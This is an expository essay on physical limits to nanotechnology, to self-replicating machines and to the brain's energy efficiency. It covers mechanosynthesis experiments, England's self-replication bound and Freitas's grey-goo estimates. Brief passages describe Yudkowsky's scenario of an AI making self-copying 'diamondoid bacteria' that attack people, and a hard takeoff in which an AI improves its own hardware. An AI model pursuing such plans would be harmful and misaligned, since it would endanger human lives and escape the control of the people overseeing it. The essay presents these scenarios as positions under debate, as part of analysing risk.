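Inspection helps most when it happens early. Suppose the error rate is one in a million and the part needs 10 million atoms. A factory that builds the whole part before testing it would succeed once in 22,000 attempts. If the factory instead builds 100 blocks of 100,000 atoms each and tests every block, it discards only about 10% of them. If the test misses one flawed block in a thousand, about 1% of the finished parts contain a flaw. The factory still has to join the blocks without damaging them, and the tests use energy.

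Redundancy compensates for flaws that inspection misses. If a component fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and has an identical backup, both fail with probability 10⁻⁸. A machine with a million such pairs then has about a 1% chance of losing any function. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a bad batch of feedstock could ruin both copies.

Drexler simplified the analysis by assuming that a single fault makes a component fail. Rintamaki objects that Drexler also expects failures to happen quickly and be easy to detect, and credits Yudkowsky with the same criticism. A part that passes its test and then degrades slowly could do more damage than one that breaks at once. Radiation, for example, can displace atoms long after the factory inspection. Rintamaki suggests adding internal sensors and long-term testing to the redundancy that Drexler already includes.

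### What microscopes have built

The existing tools most similar to Drexler's arms are scanning probe microscopes, which move a fine tip across a surface, almost touching it. In 1990 researchers at IBM used one at 4 K to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which rested on the surface without bonding to it. In 2003 a group in Japan, working at 78 K, used mechanical force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back. Rintamaki regards that experiment as the first to show that Drexler's kind of mechanosynthesis was possible.

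The most advanced results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, it is hard to know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. They scattered tall molecules thinly over a silicon surface and moved a broad, flat silicon probe above them. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the probe and can also react with it. The product grows on the probe, which can move to a fresh molecule for each step.

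The molecule is a rigid cage that stands on three legs, topped by a pair of carbon atoms and a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a highly reactive end. Barrera and colleagues lined up this end with one hydrogen atom on the probe, switched the voltage off and brought the two together, 50 picometres closer on each attempt, until something changed. The molecule took the chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. By their calculations, a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer at a distance but vanishes as the gap closes, and the transfer releases about 2 electronvolts. That is 77 kT at room temperature, so the reaction would almost never reverse even without cooling.

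The company's researchers went on to add and remove heavier atoms in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026). They pressed the same molecule against bare silicon. It left its carbon pair behind in 54% of trials and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium atom that had held the pair. The stronger bond kept the pair on the tool, which removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, carving an L shape. In a simple form of error correction, they used another tool to pick up a second atom that one step had knocked loose on the surface.

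In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) improved the placement of carbon by preparing the surface. They covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms wherever they wanted a carbon pair, so that each pair had only one easy place to attach. They placed nine pairs in an X, and added pairs on top of others to make chains of four carbon atoms.

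| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| The same | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
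| Place a second pair beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |

At these rates, the last four operations would all succeed about 70% of the time. Removing silicon worked in all 163 trials, which is encouraging but shows only that the error rate is probably below 2%. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is far below what such experiments can measure.

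Thermal motion explains few of the errors. At 4 K, kT is 75 times smaller than at room temperature, and a tool tip should move by only about a hundredth of a nanometre. In nine of the 24 failures that Cowie and colleagues recorded, the tool took a nearby hydrogen atom. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including the tool bending sideways and limits on how well they could aim it. The large improvements came from chemistry, specifically changing one atom in the tool and preparing the site.

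The papers report yields but no production speeds. Each operation involves repeated approaches, with an image after each one, and each tool molecule works only once. If, for illustration, an operation took ten minutes, Drexler's arm would be 600 million times as fast. At ten minutes per atom, building one of his 4-million-atom arms an atom at a time would take about 76 years.

### Smalley and the chemistry

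The best-known criticism of Drexler's proposal came from Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes. In 2001 he argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men debated the proposal.

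Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the other atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked what other chemistry could be as precise, and how the machine would detect and correct its errors.

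Drexler answered that the machines would work without water or enzymes. He argued that holding the reactants in position would keep them away from the wrong molecules and so prevent most side reactions. He expected suitable reactions to run millions of times a second with the reliability of digital switching, and he would handle the remaining errors with noise margins and redundancy. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, because the intended one requires the atoms to move together along a particular path. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

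This objection is about chemistry, and thermodynamics can't settle it. The experiments in Ottawa show that Smalley was wrong to think that precise reactions need a liquid or something like an enzyme. A fairly simple molecule in a vacuum, moved straight up and down, can produce the intended reaction more than 90% of the time. But he was right that controlling position is not enough. The same tool with the same motion placed carbon 54% of the time on one surface and 93% on another. Few reactions have been shown to be reliable so far, and none of them builds diamond. GiveWell reports that Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected the approach to work only with a limited range of materials.

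### Brownian motion, surfaces and friction

The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines*, raises a more thermodynamic objection. He argues that at the nanoscale, Brownian motion makes everything shake and bend, and surfaces stick to each other. Living cells use both effects, for example when proteins fold or molecules diffuse to where they are needed, but a rigid machine has to work against them.

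Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already answers the worry about shaking. The formula σ² = kT/k_s supports this view for stiff arms in a vacuum, but it supports Jones where the parts are soft. A machine working in water would also have molecules constantly hitting it and clinging to it, a problem that stiffness alone does not solve.

A more serious difficulty is that atoms on a surface may not stay where the machine leaves them. Blue and colleagues saw this even at 4 K. When they removed one silicon atom, its neighbours kept switching between several arrangements. When they removed two from adjacent rows, the remaining atoms moved and bonded in a new pattern. By contrast, the carbon pairs that Cowie and colleagues placed stayed in place for days to weeks of imaging at 4 K. A designer therefore has to choose structures that are stable on their own, which is a matter of chemistry and design.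 The only thermodynamic constraint here is that a structure with a low barrier to rearrangement will not last long at room temperature.

Another criticism concerns the mechanical computer that Drexler designed to control his machines. In this "rod logic", tiny rods slide past one another, and a knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it through. Drexler claimed that a gate would switch in 0.1 nanoseconds and dissipate less than 10⁻²¹ joules. That is about a quarter of kT, so the gates would have to be reversible.

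An online critic checked these figures against the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which ties the random thermal force on a moving part to the friction that slows it, so very low friction implies very low noise. The critic found that the thermal noise implied by Drexler's friction figure was only a few times the minimum set by quantum mechanics, which would be remarkable for warm rods rubbing against each other. The friction figure was also as low as flawless solid diamond could achieve at that speed, and the critic expected real friction and noise to be about a thousand times higher.

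The critic first suggested that heat would move a rod by about 0.7 nanometres, enough to cause an error, but later accepted that the drive mechanism, if it worked as described, would hold the rod in place. The critic also agreed that larger and slower rods would eventually work, but doubted that they could compete with transistors. Multiplying Drexler's upper limit by a thousand gives about 240 kT per switch, still below the roughly 6,000 kT of a small transistor gate. But Rintamaki points out that transistors switch in picoseconds, much faster than the rods.

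This thermodynamic argument applies to only one computer design, and it does not rule out controlling a molecular factory with electronics. But it is a reason to distrust Drexler's other friction figures, including those behind his estimate of 1.1 kilowatts.

### The path to a first machine

For a long time there was little experimental progress. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started a collaboration aimed at building commercial nanofactories by 2030, but nearly all its publications were theoretical. One simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The best version failed in four of five runs because the pair came away with the tool. In a later simulation, the tool succeeded every time.

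Moriarty, who was sceptical of Drexler's ideas but thought them worth testing, led the only experimental team. It began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurred images. Researchers working on silicon can easily repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample and back for each repair. The team switched to silicon. A computational physicist who reviewed this history in 2023 concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis had more or less ended.

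The experiments of 2025 and 2026 have revived the wider field, but they have not solved the problem with diamond. They used silicon surfaces, which are easy to clean and image, molecules that chemists had prepared in advance, and a microscope far larger than anything it makes. Drexler's route to small, fast arms starts with soft machines made of biological molecules, which would build stiffer ones in stages. Jones told GiveWell that he doubted soft machines could lead to hard ones.

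Some forecasts about AI skip these intermediate steps. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI makes "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, enter people's blood and attack at a set time. The scenario needs everything in Drexler's proposal, plus self-replication in the open. The reactive tools in the Ottawa experiments work in an ultra-high vacuum, and air or blood would quickly destroy them. A free-living machine would have to maintain a vacuum inside itself or use a different chemistry, and no known physical law forbids either.

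The head of a molecular nanotechnology company has argued online that an AI could not design such machines by thought alone, because simulations accurate enough to predict the reactions would take far too long on any computer. Faster, less accurate ones had made precise predictions that failed in the laboratory, so on this argument an AI would need years of experiments to find out which approximations to trust. An opponent replied that this only shows the problem is hard, and that a much more capable AI might find better approximations or restrict itself to designs that are easy to predict.

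Cowie and colleagues' results illustrate how little can be settled by calculation at present. Their tool leaves its carbon pair on the surface only if the bond between carbon and germanium breaks before the bond between carbon and silicon. They calculated that the germanium bond was slightly stronger, at 5.200 electronvolts compared with 5.139, but in the experiments it was nearly always the one that broke. An AI could have the same difficulty. It could also direct experiments and learn from them, but nobody has shown how many it would need.

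The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review requested by Congress, is one of the few official assessments of Drexler's proposal. According to GiveWell, the council's committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But the committee wrote that the error rates, speeds and thermodynamic efficiencies of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. In the twenty years since, researchers have measured error rates for a handful of reactions at very low temperatures. They have not measured the speed or efficiency of a mechanosynthetic factory, because no one has built any part of one.

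## Heat and growth in self-replicating machines

A machine that copies itself needs energy for every copy and has to get rid of the waste heat. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum for the heat released in making a single copy. For a large population, the supply of fuel and sunlight and the temperature of the surroundings also limit growth.

### A minimum for each copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, starts from a container that holds one replicator and the ingredients for another. Call this condition I, and call the condition with two replicators II. By the fluctuation theorem, each microscopic run from I to II is exp(σ) times as likely as its reverse, where σ is the entropy it produces in units of k. Adding up all the runs gives

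P(II → I)/P(I → II) = ⟨exp(−σ)⟩ ≥ exp(−Σ).

Here Σ is the average entropy produced in making a copy. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Suppose a replicator makes copies at a rate g, and a new copy reverts to its original ingredients at a rate δ. In a short time dt the two probabilities are g dt and δ dt, so

Σ ≥ ln(g/δ).

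If copying is a million times as fast as reverting, each copy must dissipate at least 14 kT. Making the replicator a thousand times faster or a thousand times more durable raises this minimum by only 6.9 kT. For a given dissipation, a replicator that falls apart more easily can grow faster.

England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that copies itself by forming a single new bond, with a doubling time of one hour. Water breaks such a bond in about four years, and England assumed that the true reverse reaction is even slower. The natural logarithm of the ratio of four years to one hour is 10.5, so the minimum heat released is 10.5 kT, or 6 to 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction actually releases about 10 kilocalories per mole.

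A DNA bond lasts about 30 million years in water, which raises the minimum to 26 kT, or 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction supplies. By the same formula, a DNA version running on 10 kilocalories per mole would take about a year and a half to double.

Cells copy DNA at around 1,000 letters per second, which seems to contradict this. England attributes the speed to the copying enzyme, which clamps onto the strand and should make the bonds much easier to break as well as to form. The bound restricts only the ratio of the two rates, so a catalyst that speeds up both can make growth faster without increasing dissipation.

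### The estimate for *E. coli*

An *E. coli* bacterium growing in rich broth divides every 20 minutes and contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together. Each division releases about 220 kT of heat per bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule in total.

To calculate the minimum, England needed the probability that one of two bacteria turns back into food within a division time. Nobody has seen this happen. England argued that it must be less likely than every peptide bond in a cell breaking by itself, which can be estimated from a single bond's lifetime of about 600 years. A growing cell keeps adding bonds, so the disintegration has to be quick, and its most likely duration is about a minute. The surviving cell must also end up back at the start of its cycle. England judged that this would happen most easily if it divided early and one of its daughters disintegrated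 too.

Two disintegrations have a combined probability of about exp(−6.7 × 10¹⁰), which gives a minimum heat of 42 kT per bond. The measured heat is 5.2 times that minimum. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* reported this as evidence that the bacterium copies itself almost as efficiently as possible.

A different estimate of the same probability changes the answer considerably. England (2012), a preprint with the same title, had put the minimum at 75 kT per bond. By that figure, the bacterium released less than three times the minimum heat.

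Even if the published estimate is right, it does little to limit how fast a bacterium could grow. England acknowledged that the second law might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster with the same heat per division. Under the published formula, dividing a thousand times as fast, every 1.2 seconds, raises the minimum heat per division by only about a third. England expected the speeds of particular chemical reactions to limit growth much more tightly.

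### Reverting is not the same as dying

The general inequality holds under the conditions England assumed, and *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) derived the same relation from deterministic dynamics instead of random motion. The difficulty is choosing δ. Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, objected that death cannot stand in for a true "de-birth", even for a rough lower bound. They also pointed out that a living cell gives off heat whether or not it is replicating.

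Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, went further and argued that no replicator can have the constant δ that the bound is usually taken to describe. Suppose a molecule X copies itself from an ingredient A, and X can also turn back into A unaided. The free-energy difference between A and X fixes the ratio of forward to reverse rates at the same value for copying and for unaided formation. If most copies disappear by reverting unaided, most must also appear unaided, so X is not really a self-replicator. If they disappear by the reverse of copying, two copies have to meet, so the rate of loss per copy rises with the population.

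Most replicators decay into waste products instead, and this decay has no general connection to copying. England's RNA molecule releases pyrophosphate, a small molecule, when it forms its bond, so the true reverse reaction uses pyrophosphate to break the bond. Kolchinsky notes that with enough pyrophosphate, experimenters have seen this reaction take about a minute per letter, compared with four years for water. England's assumption that the reverse reaction is slower can therefore fail.

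About 1 in 2,000 *E. coli* cells dies per generation. Using that rate as δ gives a minimum heat of 7.6 kT per division, which is less than the energy from one molecule of ATP. The actual heat is over 40 billion times greater. The claim that bacteria are within a factor of six of a physical limit therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

Another bound uses the true reverse of copying. Kolchinsky (2021), in *A thermodynamic threshold for Darwinian evolution*, considered molecular replicators in a vessel where a steady flow removes them as fast as they multiply. If the flow removes them at a rate φ and their highest possible growth rate is f, then

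Σ ≥ −ln(1 − φ/f),

where Σ is now the free energy dissipated per copy, in units of kT. Growing at half the maximum rate takes at least 0.7 kT per copy, and growing at 99% of it takes 4.6 kT. The bound applies only to certain kinds of replicator in a steady state. It limits how closely they can approach their own top speed, but it does not limit the top speed itself.

### Fuel, sunlight and waste heat

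Supply sets much tighter limits. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) analysed "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying machines turn the living world into more of themselves. He took the mass of all living things as 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23% of it carbon. Following an estimate by Drexler, he assumed that building each kilogram of machines made mostly of carbon would release 100 megajoules of heat.

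Self-replicating machines that feed on living matter may run out of fuel before they run out of carbon. Building a kilogram of carbon machinery takes the carbon from 4.3 kilograms of living matter. By Freitas's figure of about 10 megajoules of recoverable energy per kilogram, that matter supplies only 43 megajoules, less than half the energy needed to build the machinery. The machines would have to get the rest from sunlight or leave more than half of the carbon unused.

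Sunlight supplies energy slowly. The living matter on a typical square metre of land holds about 100 megajoules of chemical energy, and Freitas estimates that visible sunlight delivers at most a tenth of that in an eight-hour day. A small solar-powered machine collects energy in proportion to its area but needs energy in proportion to its volume, so a machine twice as wide takes twice as long to copy itself. For a machine one micrometre in radius that captures 5% of the light falling on it, Freitas's formula gives about 4 to 15 hours per copy. The fastest bacteria, which feed on ready-made food, take 15 to 20 minutes.

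Exponential growth ends once the machines capture all the available light. Freitas calculates that machines with 30% efficient collectors covering all the Earth's land would then take another 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things.

Machines that burn living matter can grow faster, but they heat their surroundings. In Freitas's best-known case, the conversion takes about 20 months and warms the Earth by 4 °C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection. If the surface radiates almost perfectly and greenhouse gases are ignored, a surface at 285 K gives off about 10¹⁶ watts more than one at 281 K. Freitas divides 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, by this power to get the conversion time.

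But he gives the 100 megajoules as the heat per kilogram of finished machine, and the carbon is enough for only about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. The total heat is then 1.15 × 10²³ joules, and the time falls to about four and a half months. The table gives the results for other values of the heat per kilogram.

| Heat per kilogram built | Basis | Time to build 1.15 × 10¹⁵ kg with 4 °C of warming |
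|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | Freitas's assumption | 4.4 months |
| 38 MJ | Energy plants and other organisms use per kilogram of carbon fixed (Freitas) | 7 weeks |
| 5 MJ | *E. coli* in rich broth, per kilogram of dry mass (from England's figures) | 1 week |
| 0.1 MJ | Drexler's figure for nearly reversible methods | 3 hours |

These times assume that the heat spreads evenly over the planet and escapes only as radiation. In practice, the oceans could absorb all of it and warm by about 0.01 °C, but nearly all living matter is on land, where the warming would be much greater. If heat could escape only as radiation, machines that burned 100 megajoules on each square metre in less than about a day and a half would heat the surface above the boiling point of water.

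Radiation and the heat balance follow from physical law, but the heat per kilogram is an engineering estimate that varies a thousandfold in the table. The lowest figure, 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, is about half a kT per carbon atom. Placing single atoms in steady, one-way steps with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would release about 7 megajoules per kilogram. A machine could reach the lowest figure only by recovering nearly all of its energy, and Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

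Freitas concluded that all his scenarios would allow early detection, because faster machines run hotter. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the hard numbers but had several objections. In a passage that Lorrey (2000) quoted in a reply, Finney wrote that the 20-month scenario "just doesn't make sense", because people would eventually notice the machines. He found faster growth more plausible.

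Detection may also leave little time to respond. In Freitas's scenario of solar-powered machines drifting in the air, the machines take 3.5 hours to go from dimming sunlight by 1%, which instruments can detect, to blocking it completely. He expected dust monitors to give an earlier warning, and he proposed preparing defences in advance.

### Could machines outgrow bacteria?

A self-replicating machine needs more than a short copying time to overrun the Earth. If a bacterium weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms doubled every 20 minutes without interruption, its descendants would outweigh all other life in about 34 hours. Real bacteria run out of food they can digest, and other organisms eat or infect them.

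According to an online essay, artificial replicators are unlikely to do much better. On this view, a machine that has to gather food and make all its own parts needs flexible molecules that can grip and release other molecules. Those work best in water at moderate temperatures, so the machine ends up much like a cell. Keeping a vacuum inside something that small would also take too much energy for the machine to compete with ordinary life. The argument is mainly about chemistry and design, and it has the same uncertainties as the wider dispute over rigid nanomachines.

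Some commenters added a thermodynamic argument. One cited England's sixfold figure as a sign that cells are efficient, and another said there was essentially no room to improve on how cells turn energy into copies. England's bound is too uncertain to support such a strong conclusion. A third commenter replied that solar panels are far better than photosynthesis. The essay's author answered that the first stage of photosynthesis, which turns light into chemical fuel, is slightly more efficient than a typical panel.

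Sunlight leaves room for more growth. By Freitas's figures, the living world fixes carbon using about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, less than 0.1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. But growth also takes materials. According to the essay, a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a machine made largely of a scarce element would face a tighter limit. Freitas calculates that a shortage of sulphur could make some proposed machines take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves. A designer might avoid this by choosing different materials.

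Whether self-replicating machines could outcompete living organisms is a separate question. One commenter argued that natural selection already favours organisms that copy themselves well, so a machine without a powerful new ability would lose to them. Others replied that a designer can change many parts at once, whereas evolution usually needs each small change to be useful. An engineered organism might also spread because nothing had evolved to eat or infect it, even if it used energy no better than its rivals. The essay's argument does not cover that case, because it concerns only machines that work fundamentally differently from life.

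Another reply was that the essay's argument has many steps, and an error in one or two could undo it. That is a fair criticism of the claim that such machines are impossible, but it does not show that anyone could build one. One commenter thought the question mattered little for AI risk because ordinary biology already offers ways to do enormous harm. The essay's author also considers artificial pathogens a major concern.

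## The dispute over how efficient the brain is

The idea that living things are already close to physical limits also appears in forecasts of how quickly AI could improve. The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. If physics allows a machine to do the same work with a millionth of that power, hardware could keep improving long after AI matched human intelligence. If the brain is already near the limit, hardware would have much less room to improve beyond that point.

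Yudkowsky took the first view in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Brains must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre to ready it for the next signal. He estimated that this makes their computation about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, who has a background in deep learning and graphics chips, reached the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency*, putting the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. He disputed Yudkowsky's figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* in April 2023.

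Cannell thinks the size of the gap affects how fast AI could improve after reaching human level. A millionfold gap would leave room for perhaps two more decades of hardware progress at the usual rate. An AI that improved its own hardware might make that progress in much less time, which forecasters call a hard takeoff. A small gap would make the takeoff slower.

### How many erasures 20 watts can buy

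At body temperature, 310 K, kT ln 2 is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ ideal bit erasures per second. The brain has roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, so each could erase more than 30 million bits per second. Cannell estimates that a typical synapse handles a signal only once every two seconds.

This calculation limits how many bits the brain can erase but doesn't estimate how many its work requires. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million would be right if the brain's work required about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ erasures per second, or some 70 per synapse. Published estimates of the gap differ mainly because they assume different amounts of work.

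*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts. If each calculation erased one bit, the brain would use 350,000 times the minimum energy. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the minimum. It assumes 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, each erasing 128 bits.

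| Assumed work | Minimum power | Power the brain uses for it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 1 erasure each | 29 microwatts | 10 W | 350,000 |
| 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second, 16 erasures each | 48 microwatts | 10 W | 210,000 |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 128 erasures each | 2.4 W | 3 W | 1.26 |

The last row is hard to believe. The operation count is a model's estimate of the brain's maximum, and 128 bits is the space an ordinary computer uses to store two high-precision numbers. Measurements of synapses in one part of the brain suggest a precision of about five bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if people agree on what counts as part of the system, how much noise it may have and which costs to include.

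Two physicists gave their opinions to Joseph Carlsmith, an Open Philanthropy analyst who was estimating how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. One of them, David Wolpert, accepted about 10²² erasures per second as a rough upper limit for the brain in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). Making the limit rigorous would take a large research project, because the brain constantly takes in new information, its bits are correlated with one another, and it exchanges heat with more than one bath. Wolpert expected the limit to be much too high, since a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. He thought neurons were much less efficient than ribosomes, but said he did not know.

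Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, was more definite in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). He found the upper limit very convincing and thought the brain was very unlikely to come anywhere near it. Most of the entropy the brain produces comes from processes unrelated to computing, such as cell maintenance. Some biological systems use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Engineers have found it extraordinarily hard to build useful computers near Landauer's limit, and Riedel thought it reasonable to guess that evolution had not managed it either.

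Measurements of the brain's energy use support them. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), keeping neurons and their supporting cells electrically charged while they are idle takes 38% of the brain's energy, and nerve impulses take about 13%. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts one impulse at 23 picojoules, or 7.8 billion times kT ln 2. An impulse may reach several thousand synapses, but the energy per synapse is still more than a million times kT ln 2. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) also places the brain far above Landauer's minimum, although the brain uses far less power than a supercomputer that used 400,000 watts for a "realistic" brain simulation.

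Cannell accepts that the brain uses far more energy than kT ln 2 per bit, but he thinks the right standard is much higher. His argument for that standard has three premises.

### One electronvolt per bit

The first premise is that a reliable bit needs far more energy than kT ln 2. At 0.02 electronvolts, roughly kT ln 2, the bit is wrong almost half the time. By Cannell's figures, 0.1 electronvolts reduces the error rate to 1%, and fast, reliable logic needs about 1 electronvolt, or 39 kT. He treats this energy as lost whenever the computer erases the bit, so his minimum is about 50 times Landauer's.

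A writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a computer doesn't have to lose the energy that holds a bit in place. In a paper Cannell used as a source, Michael Frank assumes in one section that all of this energy turns into heat, but explains in the next how to recover part of it. Cannell answered that every conventional computer loses all of it. He also insisted that a device can reach kT ln 2 only if it takes almost infinite time or is wrong half the time.

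He is right about time but wrong about errors, since the slow four-step eraser is reliable and still releases only about kT ln 2.

Cannell further objected to this kind of eraser because raising or lowering a barrier means switching another bit, which the computer must either keep track of or use another 40 kT to erase. But the barrier follows the same schedule whatever the data, so its position carries no information about them. He also objected that an average over many trials differs from the reliable erasure of one particular bit. In the slow procedure, however, the low error rate and the low average heat apply to the same bit, and the work hardly varies from run to run.

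Cannell's figure of 1 electronvolt is a sensible estimate if it is applied only to computers clocked in the usual way, because Riechers and colleagues calculated a minimum of about 30 kT, or 0.8 electronvolts, for present chips.

### The energy of a wire

Cannell's second premise concerns interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between the parts of a computer. He models a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt. Each tile loses one bit energy when it passes the bit to the next. This comes to about 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre of wire, or 10 femtojoules if the signal is weaker and the computer corrects the errors. The wires in real chips use roughly this much energy.

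He then applies the model to the brain, which has about a million kilometres of nerve fibres. If they carry an average of 10 bits per second, signalling takes at least about 1 watt.

DaemonicSigil objected that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it can recover its kinetic energy by slowing it down at the end.

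The physicist Steven Byrnes examined an actual wire. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises almost equally everywhere. The tiles never hold different bits, so there is nothing to erase as the signal passes.

Byrnes attributes the energy lost in chip wiring to a mismatch between the voltages that wires and transistors need. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because the energy barrier for each electron must be about 20 kT. A signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to be easily distinguished from thermal noise. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because that is much easier. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times more energy than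 necessary.

Byrnes's method also predicts how much energy wires in real chips use. With a voltage of 500 millivolts and a typical capacitance, a wire loses about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Since ordinary circuit theory gives a similar answer, the agreement between Cannell's model and real chips is weak evidence for the tiles.

One critic proposed a stricter test, 100 metres of thick commercial coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. About nine tenths of the power turns into heat along the way. By Shannon's formula, the remaining signal could still carry 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is only about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than 100 times below Cannell's lower figure. A receiver that reached Shannon's limit would be hard to build, and the calculation leaves out the electronics at each end. Cannell replied that such cables are far too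 wide for a chip and that real links of this kind use more energy. Those are good practical points, but they don't establish a minimum energy loss for wires in general.

Another commenter traced the tiles to papers by Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov on the densest possible chips. Those papers estimate the energy a switch needs to deliver its output to several nearby switches. For longer wires, they use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

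Cannell later regretted calling his wire energy "fundamental" and restated it as a trade-off in which wires can save energy by being larger or slower. As evidence, he pointed out that the thinnest nerve fibres use about as much energy per bit and nanometre as his model predicts, and that fibres with an insulating sheath use about 20 times less, which is similar to copper wiring on chips. Evolution and engineering produced wiring with similar energy use from very different materials, which suggests that better wiring is hard to make but doesn't show that either has reached a limit.

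A designer could close the gap between wires and transistors by putting a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor, or by using mechanical switches that carry hundreds of charges and so respond to a lower voltage. Byrnes thinks some such approaches would work in principle but does not expect to see them in commercial chips soon. Designers could also replace wires with optical links. One study from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a path to links that use 1 femtojoule per bit over any distance on a chip. By Cannell's figures for wires, these would save energy over distances longer than 6 to 60 micrometres. He guessed that replacing all wires longer than 100 micrometres might halve total energy use.

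### Multiplying with charge carriers

In the third premise, Cannell compares what a synapse does to a multiplication in an artificial neural network, where a stored weight multiplies an incoming signal. He assumes that the more precise synapses are accurate to about eight bits, and that they represent numbers by how many charge carriers cross the cell membrane.

Such an analogue device is noisy because each carrier may or may not cross when it should. If N carriers each go wrong with probability p, the precision in bits is roughly

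log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe N p(1 − p)).

The first term is the information a perfect count would hold, and the second is the part hidden by noise. At the brain's signalling voltage of about 70 millivolts, Cannell takes p as 0.06, which reduces the formula to about ½ log₂ N. Eight bits then require 2¹⁶, or 65,536 carriers, which he rounds up to 100,000. Each carrier takes a little under 0.1 electronvolts, so a multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, so the minimum power for all its synapses is between 0.1 and 1 watt. Adding 1 watt for the wiring brings the total to within about a factor of ten of the brain's actual power.

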